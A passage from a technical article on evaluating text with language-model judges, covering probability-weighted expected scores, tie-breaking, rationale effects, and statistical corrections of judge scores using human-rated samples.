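The expected score also loses some information. A judge that splits its probability equally between 3 and 5 produces an expected score of 4.0, the same as a judge that puts all its probability on 4. To tell these apart, a developer has to look at the spread of the probabilities.

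Liu and colleagues wanted to solve two problems. On some tasks, judges gave nearly every text the same digit, such as a 3. They also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. On SummEval, using the expected score raised GPT-3.5's average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401, but GPT-4's only from 0.502 to 0.514.

GPT-4's Kendall's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which they say make tau misleadingly high for the whole-number scores. Common versions of tau give tied pairs less weight, so a judge that gives equal scores to the difficult pairs is tested mostly on the easy ones.

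### Choosing the better of two answers

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) made the most thorough comparison in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs of answers with a known winner: 2,985 from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which all the human judges agreed. For each pair, a model earned one point for preferring the better answer and half a point for a tie.

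The expected score was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered four models, three ways of judging and five sets of questions, with and without a rationale. Only 40 of the comparisons used pointwise scoring. In the other 80, the judge saw both answers at once. With pointwise scoring, the expected score was more accurate in 19 of 20 comparisons without a rationale and 14 of 20 with one.

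The table shows the accuracy of pointwise scoring on RewardBench.

| Judge | Most probable score, with rationale | Most probable score, no rationale | Expected score, with rationale | Expected score, no rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

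Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. Without a rationale, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable scores tied in 35% of the pairs. The expected score was right in 69% of those pairs, while a tie counts as half right, so breaking the ties added about 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 percentage points, of the total gain of 7.1. In pairs without a tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

Rounding the expected score to the nearest whole number loses much of its benefit. It reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 75.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.0% to 85.2% for GPT-4o. Developers who want whole-number scores for a report can round them there and keep the decimals for comparisons.

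A longer scale did not eliminate ties when the most probable score was used. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o still gave both items the same score in 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. One reason is that judges assign more probability to round numbers. On MT-Bench with a rationale, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for each adjacent number.

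These results do not show that expected scores are closer to human ratings from 1 to 5. The judges scored from 1 to 9, and the test was whether the preferred answer got the higher score, which can happen even when both scores are inflated.

### How a rationale narrows the probabilities

Writing a rationale first made the judges' score probabilities much more concentrated. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 0.039 with a rationale and 0.103 without one, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are about 0.16 and 0.41 points on a scale from 1 to 5. With a rationale, the spread is so small that the expected score is nearly the same as the most probable one, so averaging helps less.

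This is why dropping the rationale helped the expected score more. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% with the expected score and from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most probable score. Across the four judges, the average gains were 6.5 percentage points with the expected score and 1.4 with the most probable score. The strongest judge, GPT-4o, gained least. Its accuracy with the expected score rose by 0.6 points on RewardBench and fell by 0.4 on MT-Bench.

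The narrow spread after a rationale understates how uncertain the judge is. If S is the score and r is the rationale, the total variance has two parts:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | r)] + Var(E[S | r])

The first part is the average spread in scores that remains once the rationale is fixed, and the second is the variation in scores between rationales. Reading the probabilities after a single rationale measures only the remaining spread. The judge in the earlier example gives a 3 if it detects a wrong date (70% of runs) and a 5 if it doesn't. Its spread after either rationale is almost zero, but the standard deviation of its scores over many runs is 0.9.

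Wang, Zhang and Choi used one rationale per answer, so their results don't show whether averaging over several rationales would have recovered the loss. They also tried only one way of asking for a rationale in each setting, and none of their four judges was a reasoning model.

The spread of the model's probabilities weakly predicts how much people will disagree on some criteria. On 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, which several people had each rated from 0 to 4, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.36 with that of the human ratings for correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness. For complexity and verbosity, the correlation was close to zero. A wide spread is therefore a weak reason to send an answer to a second human reader on the first three criteria only.

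### Repeated scores and ties

Without the probabilities, a developer can see the judge's uncertainty only in how its scores change from run to run. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* measures this variation by having 12 judges score each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For the most stable judges, including Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, 70% to 80% of the scores matched the most common score for that response. For Prometheus 7B and Llama 8B, the share was 40% to 50%.

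Ties were even more of a problem. On the 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs tied. That was the lowest tie rate of the 12 judges, and the highest was 69.0%. On the 1-to-10 scale, tie rates ranged from 23% to 48%. The preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people, but this doesn't affect the number of ties.

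The researchers then compared printed scores from 1 to 10 with expected scores. They measured how often each method picked the preferred answer, averaged over ten benchmarks, and how well its scores correlated with human ratings on two others, BiGGen Bench and FLASK. Each cell shows the result for the printed score, followed by the result for the expected score.

| Judge | Preferred answer picked | Correlation, BiGGen Bench | Correlation, FLASK |
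|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% → 80% | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% → 80% | 0.44 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.46 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% → 82% | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.51 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% → 64% | 0.47 → −0.06 | 0.45 → 0.29 |

For the first three judges, the expected score was better at picking winners but no better at matching human ratings. Both results make sense if the main benefit is breaking ties. A tie loses half a point when choosing between two answers, but moving a score from 4 to 4.2 barely changes a correlation over thousands of answers. Ties matter more when a developer ranks many answers to one question. With 22 answers per question, the expected score raised Llama-3.3-70B's average rank correlation with a ranking by GPT-5-Mini from 0.30 to 0.45.

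Two other ways of reading the model's internal signals gave mixed results. The first prompts the model to say whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. This probability was usually close to 0 or 1, and it correlated less well with ratings than the printed scores did. The second trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations at the place where the score would appear. For Qwen3 14B, whose expected scores had failed, the probe picked the preferred answer 78% of the time, but its scores correlated less well with ratings than the model's printed scores did. Probes also need training data and access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial judges.

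### Scores that contradict direct comparisons

A judge can score one answer higher than another but prefer the lower-scored answer when it sees both. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, argue that this happens largely because a five-point scale discards information. They prove that two different sets of probabilities can give the same printed score but different expected scores, as with answers A and B. The proof shows that such cases exist, but experiments are needed to find out how often they matter.

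The researchers measured the conflict ratio, the share of pairs in which the scores and the direct comparison disagree. A tie in one but not in the other counts as a conflict. In their own method, the judge scores on a 100-point scale. The method then rescales the probabilities of the scores so that they add up to 1, uses them to calculate the expected score, and converts that score back to the five-point scale.

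| Judge | Printed score | G-Eval's formula | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

G-Eval's simpler formula provides 74% to 95% of the improvement, depending on the judge. The rest of TrustJudge's method adds at most 1.6 percentage points. Conflicts also fall partly because of how they are defined. A tied score counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and expected scores rarely tie.

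Fewer conflicts don't make the scores more accurate. On the five-point scale, *TrustJudge*'s score was closer than the printed score to a human-checked reference score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, so neither was consistently closer. On the 100-point scale, the range was 52% to 56%.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model given further training on reasoning, did badly by either method. Its conflict ratio was 58.8% with printed scores and 49.3% with TrustJudge, far above that of the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suspect that its training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than its non-reasoning counterpart, so this may be a weakness of small models retrained in this way.

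### When the provider hides the probabilities

Some providers return only text, without token probabilities. GPT-4 did not offer them in 2023, so Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times on each text at a temperature of 1 and averaged the scores. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses the same method with 20 runs. Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) used about 100 runs in *One Prompt To Rule Them All*.

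The number of runs determines how small a difference the average can show. The standard error of an average over n runs is

standard error = σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. For answers A and B, σ is 0.6, so the standard error is 0.27 with five runs, 0.13 with 20 and 0.06 with 100. The expected scores differ by 0.4. By the usual approximation, five runs would put the answers in the wrong order about 15% of the time, and 20 runs about 2% of the time. Smaller differences need many more runs.

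The temperature has to be 1 for the averages to estimate the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature makes the most probable score more frequent. At a temperature of 0.2, the judge would give answer A a 4 in 97% of runs, and A's average would approach 4.03 instead of 4.2. Answer B's average would approach 3.97, so most of the difference between the two answers would disappear.

If the judge writes a new rationale for each run, averaging the scores across runs also accounts for variation between rationales, which a single reading of the probabilities does not.

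### Finding the right token

Even when the probabilities are available, a program has to find the position of the score to read them. This is simple if the judge writes the score first, but harder if the score follows a long rationale. Wang, Zhang and Choi looked for a fixed label when the prompt specified one. Otherwise, they used the last position where the possible scores had a combined probability above 0.5. That rule would fail on a judge that writes "4/5", because the last such position holds the 5. Wang, Zhang and Choi gave replies with no valid position the lowest score, 1, which would lower a judge's average if it happened often.

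A judge may also not follow an instruction to write only a number. In the study of latent ratings, the expected score failed completely for Prometheus because the model didn't follow the prompt. Wang, Zhang and Choi got the expected score to work with Prometheus by starting the model's reply with a label such as "Rating:", so that a number had to come next.

Long scales also cause problems because some models split a number into several tokens. If a model writes 10 as a "1" followed by a "0", the program may count the first token as a score of 1 when the judge was about to write 10. A scale from 1 to 5 avoids this problem. Qwen models split numbers into digits, which might explain why Qwen3 14B's expected scores on a scale up to 10 were so poor, though the researchers attributed this to badly calibrated probabilities.

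Some probability usually goes to tokens that are not scores, such as a space or the word "The". If the scores have a combined probability of 0.9, all of it on 4, the plain formula gives 3.6. Dividing by the combined probability gives 4. The formula for converting a score x from a scale of 1 to 100 to a scale of 1 to 5 is 1 + (x − 1) × 4/99. The formula printed in *TrustJudge* multiplies by 4/99 without the shift, which would turn a score of 100 into about 4 instead of 5.

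### Correcting a liking for certain numbers

Part of a judge's probability may reflect a preference for a number instead of the quality of the answer. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure this preference by asking the model for a random number within the scale. An unbiased model would give each number the same probability. They average the results over ten wordings of the request and correct the judge's probabilities:

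corrected P(s) ∝ P(s) × (U / R(s))^λ

Here U is the equal share (0.2 on a five-point scale), R(s) is the probability that the model picks s when asked for a random number, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model picks 4 with a probability of 0.40 and each other number with 0.15. With λ at 1, answer A's probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for scores of 3, 4 and 5 become 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48, and its expected score rises from 4.2 to 4.32. Correcting for a bias towards 4 can therefore raise the scores of a judge that already scores too high.

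The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average results for the version that puts the scoring instructions before the request for a random number. Both columns use expected scores.

| Task | Rank correlation with people, before → after | Mean squared error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 → 0.380 | 2.15 → 1.02 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 → 0.715 | 3.01 → 1.57 |
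| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 → 0.617 | 2.86 → 1.21 |
| Helpfulness of LLM answers | 0.130 → 0.138 | 1.75 → 1.69 |

Much of the improvement came from one weak judge, Llama-3.1-8B. Its correlation on sentence similarity rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. An older method, which measures the bias by giving the judge an empty input such as "N/A", did slightly better on relatedness and helpfulness.

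The correction barely improved the scores for helpfulness, the task closest to grading another model's answers. People gave the top score, 4, most often, but four of the five judges gave most answers a 3. The models had tended not to pick 3 when choosing random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more probable. A judge can evidently overuse a score for reasons unrelated to the number itself.

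Tuning λ also requires answers with human scores. When Asato and colleagues allowed values up to 10 instead of 1, the average correlation on summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the value that worked best on the tuning answers worked less well on new ones.

### Why the expected score remains inflated

Taking the probability-weighted average of the scores doesn't correct a judge that puts too much probability on high scores. Suppose people give answer A an average of 3.2 and answer B an average of 2.8, and the judge prints a 4 for both. The printed scores are one point too high on average. The expected scores, 4.2 and 3.8, put the answers in the right order, but each is still one point too high.

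Averaging moves scores at the ends of the scale inwards, the only direction they can go. An answer with a probability of 0.8 for a 5 and 0.2 for a 4 gets 4.8 instead of 5. This can make a lenient judge look slightly less inflated, but it happens even if the answer deserves the 5. At the bottom of the scale, averaging raises scores, so an answer with a probability of 0.8 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 2 gets 1.2 instead of 1.

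Some judges also put nearly all the probability on one score, so averaging barely changes the result. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, had three models score answers to questions about images from 1 to 5 and used the probabilities to calculate prediction intervals. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a single score a probability above 0.99 in 83% of cases, although it matched the human score only 32% of the time. With a probability that high, the expected score can differ from the printed one by at most 0.04 points. All three judges scored the worst answers too high, often giving about a 3 to answers that a person had rated 1.

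A developer can freely stretch or shift expected scores without changing the order of the answers. The paper on latent ratings suggests that calibration is therefore no longer a problem with these scores, but the probabilities don't show how far to shift them. For answers A and B, the right correction is to subtract one point, and a developer can learn that only from the human ratings.

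## Correcting scores with a human-rated sample

A sample of answers with human ratings shows how far a judge's scores are from people's scores. A developer can also use the sample to correct the judge's scores for thousands of answers that nobody has rated. Corrections range from subtracting the same number from every score to training a small neural network, and the more complex ones need more human ratings.

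### From subtraction to a fitted curve

In the earlier ten-answer example, the judge gives only 3s, 4s and 5s to answers that people scored from 1 to 5, and its bias is +0.9. Subtracting 0.9 turns those scores into 2.1, 3.1 and 4.1. The average then matches the human average, and the mean absolute error falls from 0.9 to 0.54. But the scores are still compressed. The worst answer gets 2.1 instead of 1, and the two best get 4.1 instead of 5.

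Subtracting a judge's average bias barely corrects its scores when its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Kumar and colleagues found an overall bias of only +0.08 for Phi-4, one of three models they used to judge answers about images. Its bias was +1.98 on answers that a person had rated 1 and −1.04 on answers rated 5. Subtracting 0.08 would hardly change either error. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because each answer had only one human rating.

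Fitting a straight line can also correct the spread. In the example, the slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the judge's scores, 0.78 / 0.49, or 1.59:

corrected score = 3.2 + 1.59 × (judge score − 4.1)

The line turns judge scores of 3, 4 and 5 into 1.45, 3.04 and 4.63, and the error falls to 0.45. It can also produce values below the scale's minimum of 1. A judge score of 2, which doesn't occur in the sample, would become −0.1, so the developer has to raise such values to 1.

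The slope of the correction depends on how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the human ones. If both have the same spread and a correlation of 0.3, an answer two points above the judge's average gets a corrected score only 0.6 points above the human average, so nearly all corrected scores are close to the human average.

A third method replaces each judge score with the average human score for the answers that received it. A judge score of 3 becomes 1.5, a 4 becomes 3.0, and a 5 becomes 4.67, which leaves an error of about 0.43. The method doesn't assume a linear relationship between judge and human scores, but the value of 1.5 is an average over only two answers, and there is no value for judge scores of 1 or 2.

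Isotonic regression fits a curve that follows the human averages but never falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose people gave an average of 2.4 to the answers a judge scored 2, and 2.1 to an equal number that it scored 3. Isotonic regression gives both groups 2.25. In the ten-answer example, the human averages already rise with the judge's score, so the curve gives the same three values as replacement. Isotonic regression is more useful for expected scores such as 3.8 and 4.2, because few answers share the same value.

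None of these methods can separate the five answers that the judge scored 4. People gave them one 2, three 3s and one 4, but all five get the same corrected score. Separating them requires more information from the judge, such as the probabilities it assigned to the other scores.

### Testing the correction on fresh answers

The error of 0.43 is too low, because the same human scores were used to set the corrected values and to test them. A fairer test leaves out one answer, fits the correction to the other nine, applies it to the answer left out, and repeats this for all ten. When answer A is left out, the only other answer with a judge score of 3 is B, which people rated 2. Replacement therefore gives A a 2 instead of 1.5, and the error on A doubles from 0.5 to 1.

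| Correction | Error on the same ten answers | Error on answers left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Subtract the bias | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Fit a line | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Replace with the human average | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Replacement has the smallest error on the answers used to fit it, but the largest error of the three corrections on answers left out. Ten answers are too few to show which method is best, but they illustrate how a correction with more values to estimate can fit more of the random variation in a small sample. This matters much less with several hundred rated answers.

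Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against adjusting a judge's prompt after looking at its disagreements with human raters and then using the same ratings to estimate its error. The judge will look more accurate on those answers than it is on others.

### Judge severity and answer quality together

When different judges score different answers, a low average may come from a severe judge or from poor answers. Patel and colleagues separated the two with their statistical model of leniency, which estimates judge severity and answer quality together. With this correction, scores from any one of their five judges placed an evaluated model within three ranks of its position according to all five.

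However, the model measures each judge's severity only relative to the other judges, so if all five are half a point too generous, the corrected scores will still be half a point too high. Treating the human raters as a sixth judge and measuring the five judges' severity relative to theirs would tie the scores to the human scale.

### Combining answers to several questions

A judge that can't score overall quality well may still give useful answers to narrower questions. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) trained a small neural network to combine such answers. GPT-3.5 read conversations between users and an assistant for computer problems, then answered nine questions in separate calls. One asked how satisfied the user would be, and the others covered qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness. Most questions had answers from 1 to 4.

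The network receives the probability of every possible answer to all nine questions and predicts how a particular human rater would answer. Some of its weights are the same for all raters, while others are specific to each rater and capture habits such as rarely giving a 4. The final score is the expected score under the predicted probabilities.

For training, 24 professional annotators rated 250 artificial conversations, which gave 741 usable sets of ratings. The network first learned to predict the answers to all nine questions, and its training then focused on satisfaction. For the final test, 13 of the annotators talked with the assistants and rated the resulting 223 conversations. The table gives the root mean squared error, which counts large errors more heavily than the mean absolute error, and the Pearson correlation with the human ratings of satisfaction.

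| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's most probable score | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| Judge's expected score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Always the average human rating from training | 0.82 | – |
| Network, satisfaction question only | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Network, nine questions, no weights for single raters | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| Full network | 0.422 | 0.350 |

The uncorrected judge did worse than a constant guess, and correcting its satisfaction score alone did only slightly better than that guess. Most of the improvement came from the other questions and from the weights for individual raters. When the researchers left out the question about whether the assistant gave citations, the error rose to 0.573 and the correlation fell to 0.075. Leaving out the question about redundancy made almost no difference.

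The errors and correlations are hard to reconcile. On the artificial conversations, a constant guess had an error of 0.82, while the full network had an error of 0.396 and a correlation of 0.401. If both of the network's figures cover all the ratings together, a correlation of 0.401 means the error could not be lower than about 0.75. The two figures may come from different groupings of the data. Until that is clear, the modest correlation is the safer guide to how well the network distinguishes good conversations from bad ones.

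The training and test conversations were also all about Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so the results don't show whether the network would work on another subject.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, predict human scores from a language model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token, instead of having the model write a score. They fit a regression from the hidden states to human scores from 1 to 5. With 700 conversations scored by experts, the regression reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. When prompted to score the same conversations, the model that supplied the hidden states reached 0.62, and a larger model, Qwen3-Max, reached 0.73. Only the regression learned from the 700 scores, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of hidden states from the benefit of human ratings.

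The mix of scores in the training sample mattered a lot. Most conversations had middling scores, and training on this natural mix lowered alpha to 0.62. The researchers avoided this by giving unusual conversations more weight. The method requires access to the model's internals and a new regression for each new base model, although the same 700 ratings can be reused.

### Correcting a system's average

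Developers often need only the average score of a system, for example to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. Errors on single answers then matter less, because many of them cancel out. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge scores with a few human ratings:

corrected average = judge's average over all answers − average of (judge score − human score) over the rated answers

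*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size. The rated answers must be a random sample of the answers the developer wants to evaluate.

The estimate is the same as subtracting the bias. The method's main addition is an honest margin of error, because the bias is itself only an estimate. If the rated answers are separate from the rest, the standard error is

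standard error = √(s_J² / N + s_D² / n)

where s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores on N answers, and s_D is the standard deviation of the gaps between judge and human scores on n rated answers. Suppose that N is 1,000, n is 100, and both standard deviations are 0.74, as they are in the ten-answer example when estimated as for a sample. The 95% margin of error is then 0.15 points either way. A developer who subtracts the bias and treats the 1,000 corrected scores as if they were human ratings would report a margin of 0.05, which is three times too small.

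The judge's scores are still useful because they reduce the number of human ratings needed. Given the spread of human scores in the example, the 100 human ratings alone would give a margin of 0.26, and reaching 0.15 would take about 290.

A poor judge can add more noise than information. A newer version of the method therefore gives the judge's scores a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average on the rated answers + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the rated answers)

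Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The method uses the data to set λ to the value that gives the smallest margin.

Arawjo uses an earlier formula to express the gain as an effective number of human ratings:

effective ratings = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

Here r is the correlation between judge and human scores, and N includes the rated answers. With 30 rated answers out of 300 and an r² of 0.4, the result is 47, so using the judge is equivalent to adding 17 human ratings. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and not using a judge with an r² below 0.2. The judges in Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56, or an r² of 0.22 to 0.31, so they would have saved only a little human work.

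High agreement with human raters doesn't remove the need for a correction. Arawjo averaged the scores from 1 to 5 that six language-model judges gave to 860 essays by English learners on four topics. On 30 essays per topic, the weighted kappa between the judges and two trained raters was 0.66, which researchers usually call "substantial agreement". The judges' scores differed significantly between topics on a standard test (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

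The false result arose because the judges' bias varied by topic. They scored essays on being busy 0.15 points too high and essays on distance learning 0.06 points too low. These errors are small, but with about 200 essays per topic they were enough to produce a significant result. A test corrected by prediction-powered inference showed no significant difference (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of essays to rate, the corrected test gave a significant result 5% of the time, which is the expected rate of false positives at the usual threshold.

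In simulations of scores from 1 to 5, uncorrected tests gave the most false results when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. This happens because even a small difference in bias stands out clearly when a judge makes little random error.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human ratings for each system or group in a comparison. If every system gets the same questions, people should rate each system's answers to the same subset of them. A report should give the judge's exact version and prompt, how the researchers chose the rated answers, how well the human raters agreed, the r² for each group, and the corrected result with its margin of error.

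Some measures combine several judgements into one score. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search results, where people rate single documents but the developer wants to measure the quality of the whole list.

### Judges that approve too much

For a judge that only passes or fails answers, the correction depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of good answers, then

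pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the two rates from human labels and solve for θ:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and fails 70% of incorrect ones (a specificity of 0.7). It passes 60% of answers from a system that is right 50% of the time, and 84% from one that is right 90% of the time. It overstates the weaker system's accuracy by 10 percentage points and understates the stronger one's by 6, so subtracting one average bias can't correct both.

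The correction can need many labels. In Lee and colleagues' example with this judge, about 200 labels produce a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but the pass rate is 30%, which corresponds to a system that is never right. By their variance formula, a system that is right half the time would need about 640 labels, split equally between right and wrong answers. They reduce the number by labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more labels for whichever kind of answer contributes most to the uncertainty.

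Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore applied the same relationship to many judges at once in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and all 14 then judged whether each piece was valid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could approve nearly everything and still have high overall accuracy.

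With a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.20, the denominator in the formula is only 0.17, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate would become an error of almost six points in θ. Jain and colleagues therefore used the 196 pass rates to estimate together the validity rates of all 14 feedback writers and both error rates of all 14 judges. A penalty kept the estimates close to the known values for writers whose feedback people had checked. The table shows the largest error in a writer's estimated validity rate.

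| Method | Largest error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing badly formed replies | 4.8 |
| Fail if at least 4 judges say fail, after repair | 2.8 |
| Regression without human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with five labelled writers | 1.2 |

The difference in accuracy between the regression with five labelled writers and the rule that fails feedback on four votes is smaller than it looks, because 1.2 is the regression's average error, while 2.8 is the rule's worst error among six writers. People had labelled the feedback of only six writers, so the regression was fitted on five and tested on one at a time. The true rates were also similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each writer's rate from the average of the other five, without any judge, would have given an average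 error of 2.3 points. The regression did better than that, but a test with more varied writers would be more convincing.

The verdicts here are pass or fail, so the figures are not direct evidence about scores from 1 to 5. An equivalent correction for a five-point scale would need 20 rates per judge instead of two, because each of the five human scores has its own set of probabilities for the judge's five scores. Estimating them would take far more labels.

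### When a correction fails elsewhere

Even if the judge stays the same, a correction depends on the mix of answers in the rated sample. In the ten-answer example, answers that the judge scored 4 had an average human score of 3.0. For a weaker system that produced only the six worst answers, that average would be 2.75. For a stronger one that produced only the seven best, it would be 3.25. Correcting every judge score of 4 to 3.0 would therefore overrate the weaker system and underrate the stronger one.

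Lee and colleagues' formula allows for a change in the share of good answers, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when they change. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points. The true lead was 4.8.

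| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using the same error rates across models made a wrong result worse, and the result also looked certain because the 95% intervals excluded zero. This happened because both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 when verdicts are uninformative, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Using separate labels for each model put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

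Jain and colleagues' regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every system. This may have been roughly true of their six writers, but Fiedler's results show that a developer needs some labels for each new system's outputs to check this assumption. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, and making weaker claims when these rates differ between systems or when the judge is poor.

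A new version of the judge also requires a new correction, since severity can shift by half a point between versions. This takes much less work than correcting for a new system, because the developer can run the new judge on answers people have already rated. A new task or criterion needs new human ratings, because the old ones don't show how the judge scores on it.

### Prediction intervals for single answers

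A corrected score of 3.0 may be close to what a person would give, or two points off. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the human score a stated share of the time, such as 90%. Conformal prediction is a general method for building these intervals from human-rated answers that were not used to fit the correction. If 90% of the corrected scores in a large sample of such answers are within one point of the human score, an answer with a corrected score of 3.0 gets an interval from 2 to 4. The exact method widens the interval slightly to allow for the size of the sample.

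Kumar and colleagues used a more flexible version, in which the interval's width depends on the probabilities the judge gives to the five scores. They tested it on 5,717 answers about images, using half of them for fitting. With the judge LLaVA-Critic, the 90% intervals had an average width of 3.05 points. A scale from 1 to 5 spans only four points, so such an interval rules out very little. Extending the ends to whole scores increased the average width to 3.60 points.

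The same judge and method gave an average interval width of only 0.68 on a set of image captions. Captioning is a single, well-defined task, and each caption's score was an average over several people. The other set covered 14 kinds of task and had one rating per answer. Wide intervals may reflect noisy human ratings as well as a poor judge, because the interval has to cover the score that one rater happened to give. The sets differ in both the variety of tasks and the number of ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference in width.

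A judge can rank answers fairly well on a task and still have wide intervals for that task. Of the 14 tasks, LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated most strongly with human scores on questions about charts (0.51), but the intervals for those questions had an average width of 3.08.

The 90% guarantee applies to the average over all answers, not to every group. Once extended to whole scores, the intervals contained the human score 98% of the time overall, but only 88.9% of the time for answers that people had rated 1. A developer looking for very bad answers should check that group separately. The guarantee also assumes that new answers resemble the rated ones, so it can fail in the same situations as the corrections.

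### Human labels compared with other improvements

Jain and colleagues needed about 200 hours to label some 5,000 pieces of feedback, or about two and a half minutes each. At that speed, two people could each rate 30 answers in a little over an hour, which meets Arawjo's minimum for one system. The 700 ratings that Sun and colleagues used would take one person almost 30 hours. Correcting an average is therefore practical for most projects, while correcting single scores with a network or regression makes more sense when the judge will score very many similar answers.

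Adding judges takes more computing but no human time. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, averaging three judges reduced the typical deviation from human scores by more than a third, but averaging can remove only errors that differ between judges. In Jain and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the invalid feedback got past every judge, so no vote could recover those cases. Arawjo's false result came from an average of six judges. *CARE* (2026) warns that combining judges can even compound their biases. When Kumar and colleagues combined the score probabilities of all three judges, the intervals were wider (3.14 points) than with the best judge alone (2.85).

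Better anchors take some time to write, but only once, and they improve every score. They can also separate answers that would otherwise tie, which a later correction cannot do. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity test, the most detailed prompt produced about a quarter less error than the shortest. Like better anchors, averaging an ordinary scale with a reversed one needs no human ratings, but it does not remove a judge's leniency.

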